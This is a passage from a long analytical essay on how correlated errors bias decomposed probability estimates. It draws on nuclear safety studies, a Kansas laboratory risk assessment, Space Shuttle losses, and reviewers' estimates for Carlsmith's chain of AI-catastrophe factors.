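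Negative correlation between the errors narrows the range. Six quantities can't all move in opposite directions to one another, so the lowest correlation that all 15 pairs can share is −0.2, at which the errors cancel completely.

### Two valves and one failure rate

Nuclear engineers use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for errors that come from using the same data twice. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan introduced it in 1981, according to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014). For example, two valves of the same model have the same failure rate, so any uncertainty about that rate applies identically to both.

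Suppose the chance that a valve fails is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. The average is 5%, and squaring it gives 0.25% for the failure of both. But the valves are either both good or both bad, so the right figure is the average of 0.01% and 0.81%, which is 0.41%. In general, for an uncertain failure probability X,

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

Squaring the mean of X underestimates the mean of X², and the error grows with the uncertainty about X. If X is lognormal, the mean of X² is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of ln X.

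Kim and colleagues worked this out for an accident in which high-pressure water from the reactor's cooling system bursts into pipes built for low pressure. In the main path to this accident at the Korean plants they studied, two motor-operated valves in a row rupture and a relief valve fails. Treating the valves' failure rates as independent gave one accident in about 560 million years of operation, while including the correlation between them gave one in about two million years, 286 times as often.

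Most of that increase comes from the existing analysis's assumption that the valve's rupture rate has a 90% range from one-fiftieth of its median to fifty times its median, which makes σ about 2.38 and e^(σ²) about 286. With data from another source, which gave a narrower distribution of a different shape, Kim and colleagues found an increase of only 4.3 times. The choice of data affected the accident rate more than the correlation did. The two sources gave rates that differed by a factor of about 1,400 before the correction for correlation and about 92,000 after it. These accidents are too rare for historical records to show which source gives the more accurate rate.

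The correction doesn't deal with common-cause failure, where one event disables several components. Even if engineers knew the valves' failure rate exactly, a careless maintenance crew could damage both valves on the same afternoon. Apostolakis examined common causes of failure in systems with spare components in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (1975). Choi's *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (2017) treats correlated data and common-cause failures as separate challenges to the usual assumption of independence. An analyst has to allow for errors in the catalogue's failure rate and for events that damage several components at once.

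For a whole plant, the state-of-knowledge correlation often makes little difference. In *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* (2018), Choi applied the correction to a model with 24,083 combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core. Components with shared data appeared together in 3,641 of them. The estimated rate of core damage rose by less than 1%, from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years. Separate simulations of the same model, with 100,000 draws each, gave rates from 1.071 to 1.142, so chance variation between simulations was larger than the effect.

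Choi gives two reasons for such small effects. Most of the many ways a plant can fail don't involve two components with the same data, and engineers with records from their own plant rely less on shared catalogues. However, software usually discards combinations of failures that look too rare to matter, and a combination may look that rare only because the software left out the correlation.

A chain such as Carlsmith's is more like the valve accident than the whole plant. It describes a single path, so other paths can't dilute the effect, and the same person estimates all of its factors. But its probabilities are much larger than a valve's failure rate, which limits how far off the simple product can be. If six factors each average 50%, their joint probability can't exceed 50%, so the simple product of 1.6% can be at most 32 times too low.

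### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

Two official risk assessments of the same planned laboratory gave very different results. The US Department of Homeland Security planned to build it in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other dangerous animal infections. Congress ordered an assessment of the site and then a revised one, and barred spending on construction until independent scientists had reviewed each, as the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) explains. Both assessments covered accidents but not deliberate release.

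The 2010 assessment implied a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. The 2012 assessment put the chance of an escape at 0.11%, more than 600 times lower. The real gap is larger, because the 70% counted only escapes that led to outbreaks, and only from the two most dangerous scenarios, while the 0.11% counted any escape from 142 kinds of event.

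In its *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012), the National Research Council's committee accepted that better building plans might explain some of the drop, but concluded that the new assessment underestimated the risk. One of its main criticisms was that the analysts had treated all events as independent, which it thought could have caused a serious underestimate and misranked the causes of risk.

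Suppose, for example, that a laboratory worker forgets a respirator in one of every hundred shifts, and a supervisor misses such a mistake one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives one unnoticed mistake in a thousand shifts. But if most of the forgetting happens on understaffed nights, when the supervisor misses half of the mistakes, the true rate could be several times higher.

The committee also thought the rates of human error assumed in the factors were far too optimistic, and said that the analysts had described optimistic values as conservative. If three factors in a chain are each ten times too low, their product is a thousand times too low, which is more than the ratio between the 70% and the 0.11%.

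The committee thought the assessment had also erred in the other direction, overestimating the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because it ignored how strong the building would be. The assessment estimated that those hazards were about 20 times more likely to cause an escape than everyday operations, so its figure for everyday operations must have been only about 0.005% over 50 years. The 2010 assessment had rated human error the most likely cause of an escape.

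The case is good evidence that professional analysts multiply dependent probabilities as if they were independent, even under congressional scrutiny. It tells us little about how much harm this does, because the committee didn't say how much of the drop came from dependence and how much from low error rates or better building plans. It also doesn't show that 70% was right, since an earlier committee had criticised the first assessment's methods too and thought that it understated the risks.

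### Carlsmith's reviewers

If shared beliefs drive reviewers' estimates for all six of Carlsmith's factors, reviewers who give one factor a high probability should tend to give the others high probabilities too. One writer on the multiple-stage fallacy checked this by calculating the correlation between reviewers' estimates for each pair of factors. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each had an independent 50% chance of being positive, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

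The writer warned readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4% figure. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people, so they aren't independent and the figure is not a valid test result. The writer had also left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in some of Nate Soares's answers by splitting combined figures into equal parts. The writer wondered, too, whether the post would have included the calculation if it had come out the other way.

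The result also depends on two people. Soares gave high answers throughout, while the philosopher David Thorstad gave some extremely low ones, including 0.1% for the third factor. Among the other nine people, 11 of the 15 correlations are still positive, which is much less striking.

The pattern would affect the combined estimate, as a different calculation shows. Ten reviewers, including Soares in his six-factor version, gave a number for every factor. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the ten products gives 17%, compared with 7.6% if the answers to each factor are averaged first and the averages multiplied.

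Someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right should believe the second figure. Each reviewer's set of answers then represents one possible world. If the first three factors came true, a reader who had trusted all ten reviewers equally should put more trust in the reviewers who had expected them. The average answer to the fifth factor, permanent disempowerment, is 57%, but it rises to 81% when the reviewers are weighted by how strongly they had predicted the first four factors.

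Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, account for about two-thirds of the 17%. Leaving out Soares lowers the two figures to 5.6% and 11%, but the second is still about twice the first. The ten invited reviewers are also not a random sample of informed opinion, and weighting them equally is arbitrary. The calculation gives no reason to prefer 17% as an estimate of the risk, but it shows that multiplying the reviewers' average answers can produce a figure half as large as the average of their individual totals.

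The reviewers could differ on all six factors even if each conditioned well on the earlier ones, because their general views about technology and institutions can influence every estimate. The writer suggested, for instance, that someone who expects AI progress to come in sudden jumps will tend to think both that safety is hard and that a takeover would succeed. If that person is wrong about sudden jumps, both estimates will be too high.

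### Experts who share sources

Averaging several experts reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If m experts each have an error with variance s², and every pair of experts has a correlation c, then

variance of the average = s² (1 + (m − 1) c) / m

If nine experts make independent errors, the average of their answers has one-ninth the variance of a single answer. If the correlation c between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average has five-ninths the variance, which is more than the average of two independent experts would have. At that correlation, adding a hundred more experts would barely help, because the variance can never fall below half that of a single answer.

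Shared sources also make experts look more reliable than they are. In the same example, the spread of the experts' answers around their own average would be only about 70% of their typical error. An analyst who judged the estimate's uncertainty by their disagreement would be too confident.

Experts who rely on the same sources can also share errors that affect several factors at once. Suppose nine cybersecurity experts all rely on reports by companies that sell protection against ransomware, and those companies exaggerate both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, as SaferAI's models do, would preserve the differences between optimists and pessimists, but it wouldn't reveal an exaggeration that all nine had accepted. Choosing experts with different sources, or asking each expert one extra question about where their figures came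 from, would help more than adding experts.

### Choosing a remedy

The most informative remedy is to model the shared cause. The forecaster identifies what would affect several factors at once, estimates the whole chain separately for each possibility, and averages the products, weighting each by the probability of that possibility. Suppose the shared cause is whether AI safety turns out to be hard, which the forecaster considers 40% likely. Three later factors might have chances of 80%, 70% and 60% if it is hard, and 20%, 20% and 10% if it is easy. The products are 33.6% and 0.4%, so the total is 0.4 × 33.6% + 0.6 × 0.4% = 13.7%. Averaging each factor over the two cases before multiplying would give 44%, 40% and 30%, and a product of only 5.3%.

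A simulation does the equivalent by drawing the shared quantity once per round. US regulators, in guidance that Choi quotes, tell nuclear analysts to draw one failure rate per round and use it for every component whose data come from the same source. The program then calculates X × X instead of X₁ × X₂. This takes little computation and is exact when engineers know which components share data. A forecaster of unprecedented events has to guess what the shared causes are, and the model will omit any that nobody thinks of.

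Asking experts about dependence directly is harder than it sounds. For two yes-or-no events with a correlation of ρ,

P(A and B) = P(A) P(B) + ρ √(P(A) (1 − P(A)) P(B) (1 − P(B)))

In the example of two worlds, any pair of factors has a correlation of 0.64, which raises the estimated chance that both happen from 25% to the correct 41%. But few people could say whether their beliefs about two events imply a correlation of 0.64 or 0.3, and some answers are impossible. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues show that events with probabilities of 30% and 20% can only have a correlation between −0.33 and 0.76, since the more likely event must sometimes happen without the other. Six events have 15 such correlations, and even knowing them all isn't enough to calculate the chance that all six happen. It is simpler to ask how likely B would be if A had happened. But the chain already required that conditional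 probability, so asking for it helps the expert only if the question prompts them to think about what A would reveal.

An analyst who knows nothing about how events depend on each other can still calculate bounds on the probability that they all occur. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet published these bounds in 1935. For two events, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of the two probabilities. For six events, the lower bound is the sum of the probabilities minus five, or zero if that is negative.

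How useful these bounds are depends on the probabilities. Six factors of 50% could have a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 50%, which is almost no information. If six safeguards each work 95% of the time, the probability that all six work is between 70% and 95%. It would be 74% if they were independent, which is near the bottom of that range. The chance that at least one safeguard fails is therefore at most 30%, and a regulator who can accept that risk doesn't need to know how the failures are related.

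Miralles-Dolz and colleagues compared several assumptions for a pressure tank that can burst if its switches and relays fail. They gave each component a range of failure probabilities.

| Assumption about dependence | Probability that the tank fails |
|---|---|
| All events independent | 0.0030% to 0.0041% |
| Partly known, with a different assumption at each step | 0.0029% to 0.0066% |
| Unknown | 0.0025% to 0.0191% |

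Suppose the tank's failure probability must not exceed 0.01%. The tank meets that standard in the first two rows, but in the third the analyst can't tell whether it does. In a second version, with distributions for some of the components, the probability of meeting the standard was at least 97% under independence but could be anything from 0% to 100% under unknown dependence. These bounds are valid, but they allow for extreme kinds of dependence that an engineer who knows the tank could often rule out.

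Varying r in the formula for ranges takes the least work. The analyst repeats the calculation with correlations such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and reports all three results. Using one correlation for every pair of factors is crude, because an expert's errors about attackers and payments may be much less closely related than their errors about two technical steps. Varying r can still show that a decision depends on the assumed correlation. In the ransomware example, a regulator who would act if the expected total were above $5 million would do nothing if r were zero, but would act if r were above about 0.04.

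Before using any of these corrections, the analyst has to find out whether the experts have already allowed for dependence between the factors. A forecaster who answers 50%, 82%, 89% and then 90% three times has done so, and multiplying those answers gives the right total of 26.6%. If the analyst then puts a distribution around each answer and links the distributions with a positive correlation, the mean will be higher than 26.6%, because the analyst has counted the same dependence twice.

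## Checking the result against a direct estimate and against outcomes

Forecasters can check the product of their factors with little effort by comparing it with a direct estimate of the same event, but they have to make the direct estimate first. Most of the superforecasters who gave a total for Carlsmith's scenario seem to have calculated it from their own factors, and a total calculated that way can't serve as an independent check.

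The direct estimate and the product of the factors must describe the same event. A direct estimate of existential catastrophe from AI covers routes that Carlsmith's six statements leave out, so it should be somewhat higher than the product of their probabilities. Each forecaster should also compare their own two numbers, since group figures such as the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% can differ even when every member is consistent.

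### Tracing the gap

Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's six factors, which multiply to 5.1%, but had directly estimated a 15% chance that all six statements are true. To locate the disagreement, the forecaster can directly estimate the chance that the first three statements are all true. If that estimate is 22%, close to the 20.8% their factors give, the disagreement must come from the last three statements. A total of 15% would require a 68% chance that those three are true given the first three, but their factors multiply to only 25%. Estimating the fourth and fifth statements together would narrow the source further.

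The forecaster then has to decide which figure to change. They might realise that they gave 40% for permanent disempowerment without really imagining a world in which AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, and raise it. Or they might realise that they gave 15% without considering how hard people would fight back after such damage, and lower that figure.

Sometimes no single factor looks wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%, much lower than their own intuition and lower than the 10% to 45% given by the judges of the Open Philanthropy contest they were entering. They considered whether they had missed other routes or failed to condition on the earlier steps, decided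 they had not, and abandoned their previous view.

They did make some estimates conditional, such as raising the chance of a war because a country that feared a rival's AI might attack. They also conceded that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but thought the factors would have to be unreasonably high for the result to exceed 10%. But ten equal factors of 79% would give about 10%, and their own factors have the same product as ten of about 58%.

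### Combining the two estimates

If the forecaster can't explain the gap, they can average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, worked out how to do this. They treat a person's answers as a surveyor treats slightly inconsistent measurements of angles and distances. They model each answer as a settled opinion plus some error, and weight it by one divided by the variance of that error.

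In one of their examples, a man directly estimates a 35% chance that he will die of cancer. He also gives a 40% chance that he will develop cancer and a 70% chance that it will kill him if he does, which multiply to 28%. Suppose his errors in all three answers are independent and equally large. A one-point error in the 70% moves the product by only 0.4 points, and a one-point error in the 40% moves it by 0.7. The product's variance is therefore 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 times that of the direct estimate, and

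reconciled estimate = (35% + 28% / 0.65) / (1 + 1 / 0.65) = 31%

Its variance is about 2.5 times smaller than that of the direct estimate alone.

Reconciling two estimates improves precision (one divided by the variance) less when their errors are correlated. In another example, someone directly estimates a 70% chance of an energy crisis and gets 65% by averaging over two cases. The reconciled figure is 67% whether or not the errors are correlated, but precision triples if the errors are independent and rises by only half if their correlation is 0.5.

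Correlation between errors can change the reconciled figure a great deal in a long chain, although Lindley and colleagues concluded that it generally has little effect. Suppose a forecaster multiplies six factors to get 5% but directly estimates 15%, and that the direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3 and each of the six factors by a factor of 1.5. If the errors in the factors are independent, averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, weighted by precision, gives 8%. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the product is much less precise, and the average rises to 11%.

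The result also depends on the choice of scale. If this forecaster assumed, as in the cancer example, that every answer was off by the same number of percentage points, the product would get about 19 times the weight of the direct estimate, and the result would be under 6%. Lindley and colleagues suggest that a scale based on odds may be better for small probabilities.

Reconciliation recovers what a person believes, but that belief may be wrong, so the paper also describes a second approach, in which an outside analyst adjusts the person's answers based on their forecasting record. If a meteorologist always says 60% before wet days and 40% before dry ones, an analyst who hears 60% should be certain of rain. An analyst can't make this kind of adjustment for catastrophes because nobody has a comparable record of forecasting them.

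### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

An analyst with many forecasters can also give less weight to people whose own answers conflict. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. Their method adjusts each person's answers to make them coherent, then gives more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. It improved on a plain average by up to 30%.

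The experiments used 58 psychology students and 60 general-knowledge topics. A student might give a 60% chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, 30% that Buzz Aldrin was, and 70% that it was one or the other. (These numbers are invented.) The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 90%. The nearest coherent answers are about 53%, 23% and 77%, each 6.7 points from the original. The student's incoherence is the distance between the two sets of answers:

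√(3 × 0.067²) = 0.115

One possible weight is e^(−10 × 0.115), or 0.32, so this student would count about a third as much as a perfectly coherent one.

The method also works on a larger scale. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied credibility weights to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than unweighted ones.

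These results seem to conflict with experiments by Wright and his colleagues, which found no relationship between coherence and calibration or accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue that those experiments were too small to detect one. They also point out that the earlier measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel, while the measure of accuracy did not. In their reanalysis of six experiments, weighting judgments by coherence made groups more accurate both on general knowledge and on problems that required combining statistical evidence. But very aggressive weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, and coherence on one task was a poor guide to accuracy on another. The weighting also worked less well when the question format made coherence trivial, as a calculated total does by making every forecaster look perfectly coherent.

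Mathematicians have proved that adjusting answers to make them consistent improves accuracy when the consistency rules only add and subtract probabilities. The proof doesn't cover rules that multiply conditional probabilities, which are needed to combine a chain of factors.

The closest test of chains comes from language models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models separately for P(A), P(B | A) and P(A and B), and measured how far the product of the first two was from the third. Models with larger gaps had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Checking whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100% was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. A model that answers 50% to everything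 passes that check but fails the multiplication check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

The researchers tested few models, and better models may be better at both tasks. They also built a system that replaced a model's forecasts with consistent ones. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules the researchers enforced, but not reliably more accurate. They didn't enforce the multiplication rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether closing that gap would improve accuracy. For now, a large gap is a reason to distrust a forecaster, but a small gap produced by adjusting the estimates is a weaker reason to trust one.

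### Nuclear reactors

Engineers have used decomposition to estimate the risk of reactor accidents for long enough to compare the estimates with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen for US regulators and finished in 1975, used trees of possible failures at two American plants. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per year of operation for each reactor, with an upper bound of about one in 3,000.

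In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was much more confident that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds, partly because the data were poor and the analysts had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. About ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

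The observed rate of such accidents depends on what one counts. The reactor-years below are approximate totals for the mid-2020s.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at US reactors cooled by ordinary water (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as three accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
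| The same, counting each of Fukushima's three melted cores | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

People who think the estimates were sound usually leave out Chernobyl, because its design was very different from that of American plants, and count Fukushima once. Critics count every damaged core and include early reactors. The study examined only two plants, so its claim was narrow. The American record barely contradicts it, since at a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years is 22%.

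The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the estimate. At the estimated rate, about one accident should have happened in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more is 8%. The chance of five or more core melts would be 0.4%, but that calculation treats the melts as independent, and a single tsunami led to three of them. On any of these counts the central estimate was three to eight times too low, a smaller error than people made about most of the almanac quantities. Most of the rates also lie within the study's upper bound, but they can't show whether the bound was well chosen, because the rates at individual plants may differ enormously.

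The accidents had different causes. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had recognised that small leaks and human error were dangerous, but analysts at the time mostly modelled operators failing to act and rarely modelled them doing something harmful, so this failure mode was missing. At Fukushima, the same flood hit the backup generators of several reactors at once. At Chernobyl, operators had disabled safety systems during a test, in a type of reactor outside the American study's stated scope.

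### The Space Shuttle

Before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one in every 68 flights. The chance of exactly two losses would have been 24% if the risk had been one in 100 on every flight, and about one in a million if it had been one in 100,000.

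Nobody had a large number of Shuttle flights to learn from, but the record of similar rockets was enough to show that the managers' figure of one in 100,000 needed an extraordinary justification. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about one in 25. He thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs and doubted that anyone could reach one in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes the lack of Shuttle flights when it compares the engineers' position with that of people assessing AI.

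The managers based their estimate more on engineering judgement than on multiplying measured failure rates, so it is weak evidence against decomposition. The detailed risk model that NASA's analysts built later is a better example. By 2011 they had used it to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, adding back faults that engineers had since fixed. The model gave a risk of roughly one in ten for the first flights and about one in 90 for the last ones.

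If each of the Shuttle's first 25 flights had carried a one in ten risk of loss, NASA would still have had a 27% chance of losing no more than one of them. A risk that high is therefore compatible with the Shuttle surviving its first 24 flights. The analysts already knew how both Shuttles had been lost, so the model's agreement with the record doesn't show that it could have predicted either accident.

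In *Challenger*'s case, a backup failed from the same cause as the part it backed up. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber rings, the second meant to seal the joint if the first failed, and the cold that morning stiffened both. *Columbia* was lost in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing. Managers knew that foam often hit the Shuttle, but because earlier flights had landed safely, they had come to treat it as a maintenance problem and gave this failure mode far too low a probability.

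### When the argument itself may be wrong

Accidents eventually reveal that a model of reactors or rockets has left something out. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the forecaster has to allow for that possibility beforehand. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability, which assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

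P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument does contain one.

| | Probability of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution |
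|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 99.9% | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second row, so making the report's own calculation more precise would barely change the total.

Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would need retracting if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb understood the physics involved, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion was equivalent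 to 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted four to eight million.

Long calculations are especially vulnerable to error. One analysis of the risk that a particle collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The flawed-argument term would then be larger than the bound even if only one such flaw in a million concealed a real disaster. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed an important gap in the safety argument. It had not allowed for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected bound, less than one in a trillion, was lower than the original.

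A flaw in an argument doesn't mean that its conclusion is false. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats the chance that the safety assessment is flawed as the main upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. To estimate the risk itself, one still has to multiply that chance by the chance of disaster if the assessment is flawed, and few people have any idea what that second chance is.

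Extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already almost zero. The correction hardly matters for a moderate estimate unless the chance of a flaw is also substantial. Ord and colleagues agree that the reasoning applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself, but calculate that even someone 90% sure the paper is wrong should raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

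The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If two independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only once in a million cases. Arguments that share a theory or a source of data offer much less protection.

For a decomposed estimate, the direct estimate is a natural starting point for P(X | not A), since it is what the forecaster would believe without the calculation. For example, the ten-factor framework gives a 0.4% probability of transformative AI by 2043. If there is a 10% chance that the framework is seriously wrong, and the probability in that case is 20% (well within the contest judges' range), the total is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.4%. The possibility that the framework is wrong contributes more than five times as much to this total as the framework's own estimate. A forecaster who has already averaged the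 product with the direct estimate shouldn't also make this correction, because it would count the direct estimate twice.

### Scoring the early factors

Forecasters can learn something about their accuracy before any catastrophe happens, by checking their forecasts of nearer events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about both long-term dangers and nearer events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on those questions.

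The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were equally accurate on 38 other questions, so their scores give no reason to prefer either estimate.

Individual questions can be more informative. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the outcome favours the specialists, who gave it nearly four times the probability. The result is evidence about their views on the speed of AI progress, which would affect the first factor in a chain like Carlsmith's, but it is much weaker evidence about whether humanity could regain control of a dangerous system.

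The factors for transformative AI by 2043 allow a more direct test. In each row, the last column shows what the estimate would become if that factor and all those above it came true and the ones below kept their values.

| Factor, by 2043 | Probability | Estimate if all factors so far come true |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.7% |
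| Running them costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 10% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 17% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 38% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 54% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 60% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 86% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 100% |

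None of these has been settled, but some of the evidence behind them has changed. On the first factor, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought progress was promising but saw no clear route to the algorithms. The research organisation METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete in half their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Its figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. But these long tasks are mostly in software. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected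 both results.

The paper gave driving and walking as examples of skills that had proved unexpectedly hard for AI. In 2023 it reported that the self-driving company Waymo had not reached human-level performance after 14 years. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The paper also described robots with neural networks that routinely tripped on flat ground. In April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in two hours and 40 minutes, with one fall and several battery changes. Both cases suggest that the paper was too pessimistic about these skills. But its factors require cheap, capable robots and AI that learns nearly all valuable work faster than people do.

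Fast progress in software by itself barely changes the total. Suppose the progress since 2023 was twice as likely if researchers will find the necessary algorithms by 2043 as if they won't. The first factor should then rise from 60% to 75%, and the total from 0.4% to 0.5%. Raising the first factor to 100% would bring the total only to 0.7%. Anyone who thinks recent progress has refuted the estimate therefore needs to show that it also changes the later factors, particularly the 16% for cost. If the first three factors rose to 75%, 60% and 40%, the total would be 1.9%.

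Other evidence points towards delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress. An agreement to slow down would reduce the chance of meeting the 2043 deadline.

The paper could have made its factors easier to score by adding predictions with earlier dates. For the cost factor, it might have forecast the 2026 price of having an AI system do a fixed set of office tasks that take a person an hour. It could also have forecast how much of its expected improvement in hardware cost-efficiency, at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, should happen in the first three.

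## What decomposition lets others see and dispute

Even if a decomposed estimate is no better calibrated than a direct one, it can be more useful to other people because they can examine each factor separately. An estimate is transparent if a reader can find the most influential factor, replace it and recalculate, and can see where two experts disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on comparing people's models of the world, suggests taking someone else's decomposition and filling in your own probabilities. It argues that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building a new one.

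### Twelve reviews of one estimate

Carlsmith's report is a good test case because twelve reviewers answered his questions, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A dash in the table means there is no separate number for that factor. Soares's total comes from his three-factor version, in which he gives 85% to the arrival of the systems, 95% to a premise like the difficulty of safety, and 95% to an existential catastrophe if both are true.

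| Reviewer | Systems possible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safe versions much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Reviewer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
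| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
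| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | above 77% |

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both gave a total of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thinks the systems probably won't exist by 2070 but would be very dangerous if they did. The anonymous reviewer expects the systems to exist, and people to learn from early warnings before the damage reaches $1 trillion. If someone built such systems next year, Wallace's figures would imply a 17% chance of permanent disempowerment, while the anonymous reviewer's total would rise only to 2.5%. A reader who saw only the two totals would expect both reviewers to react the same way.

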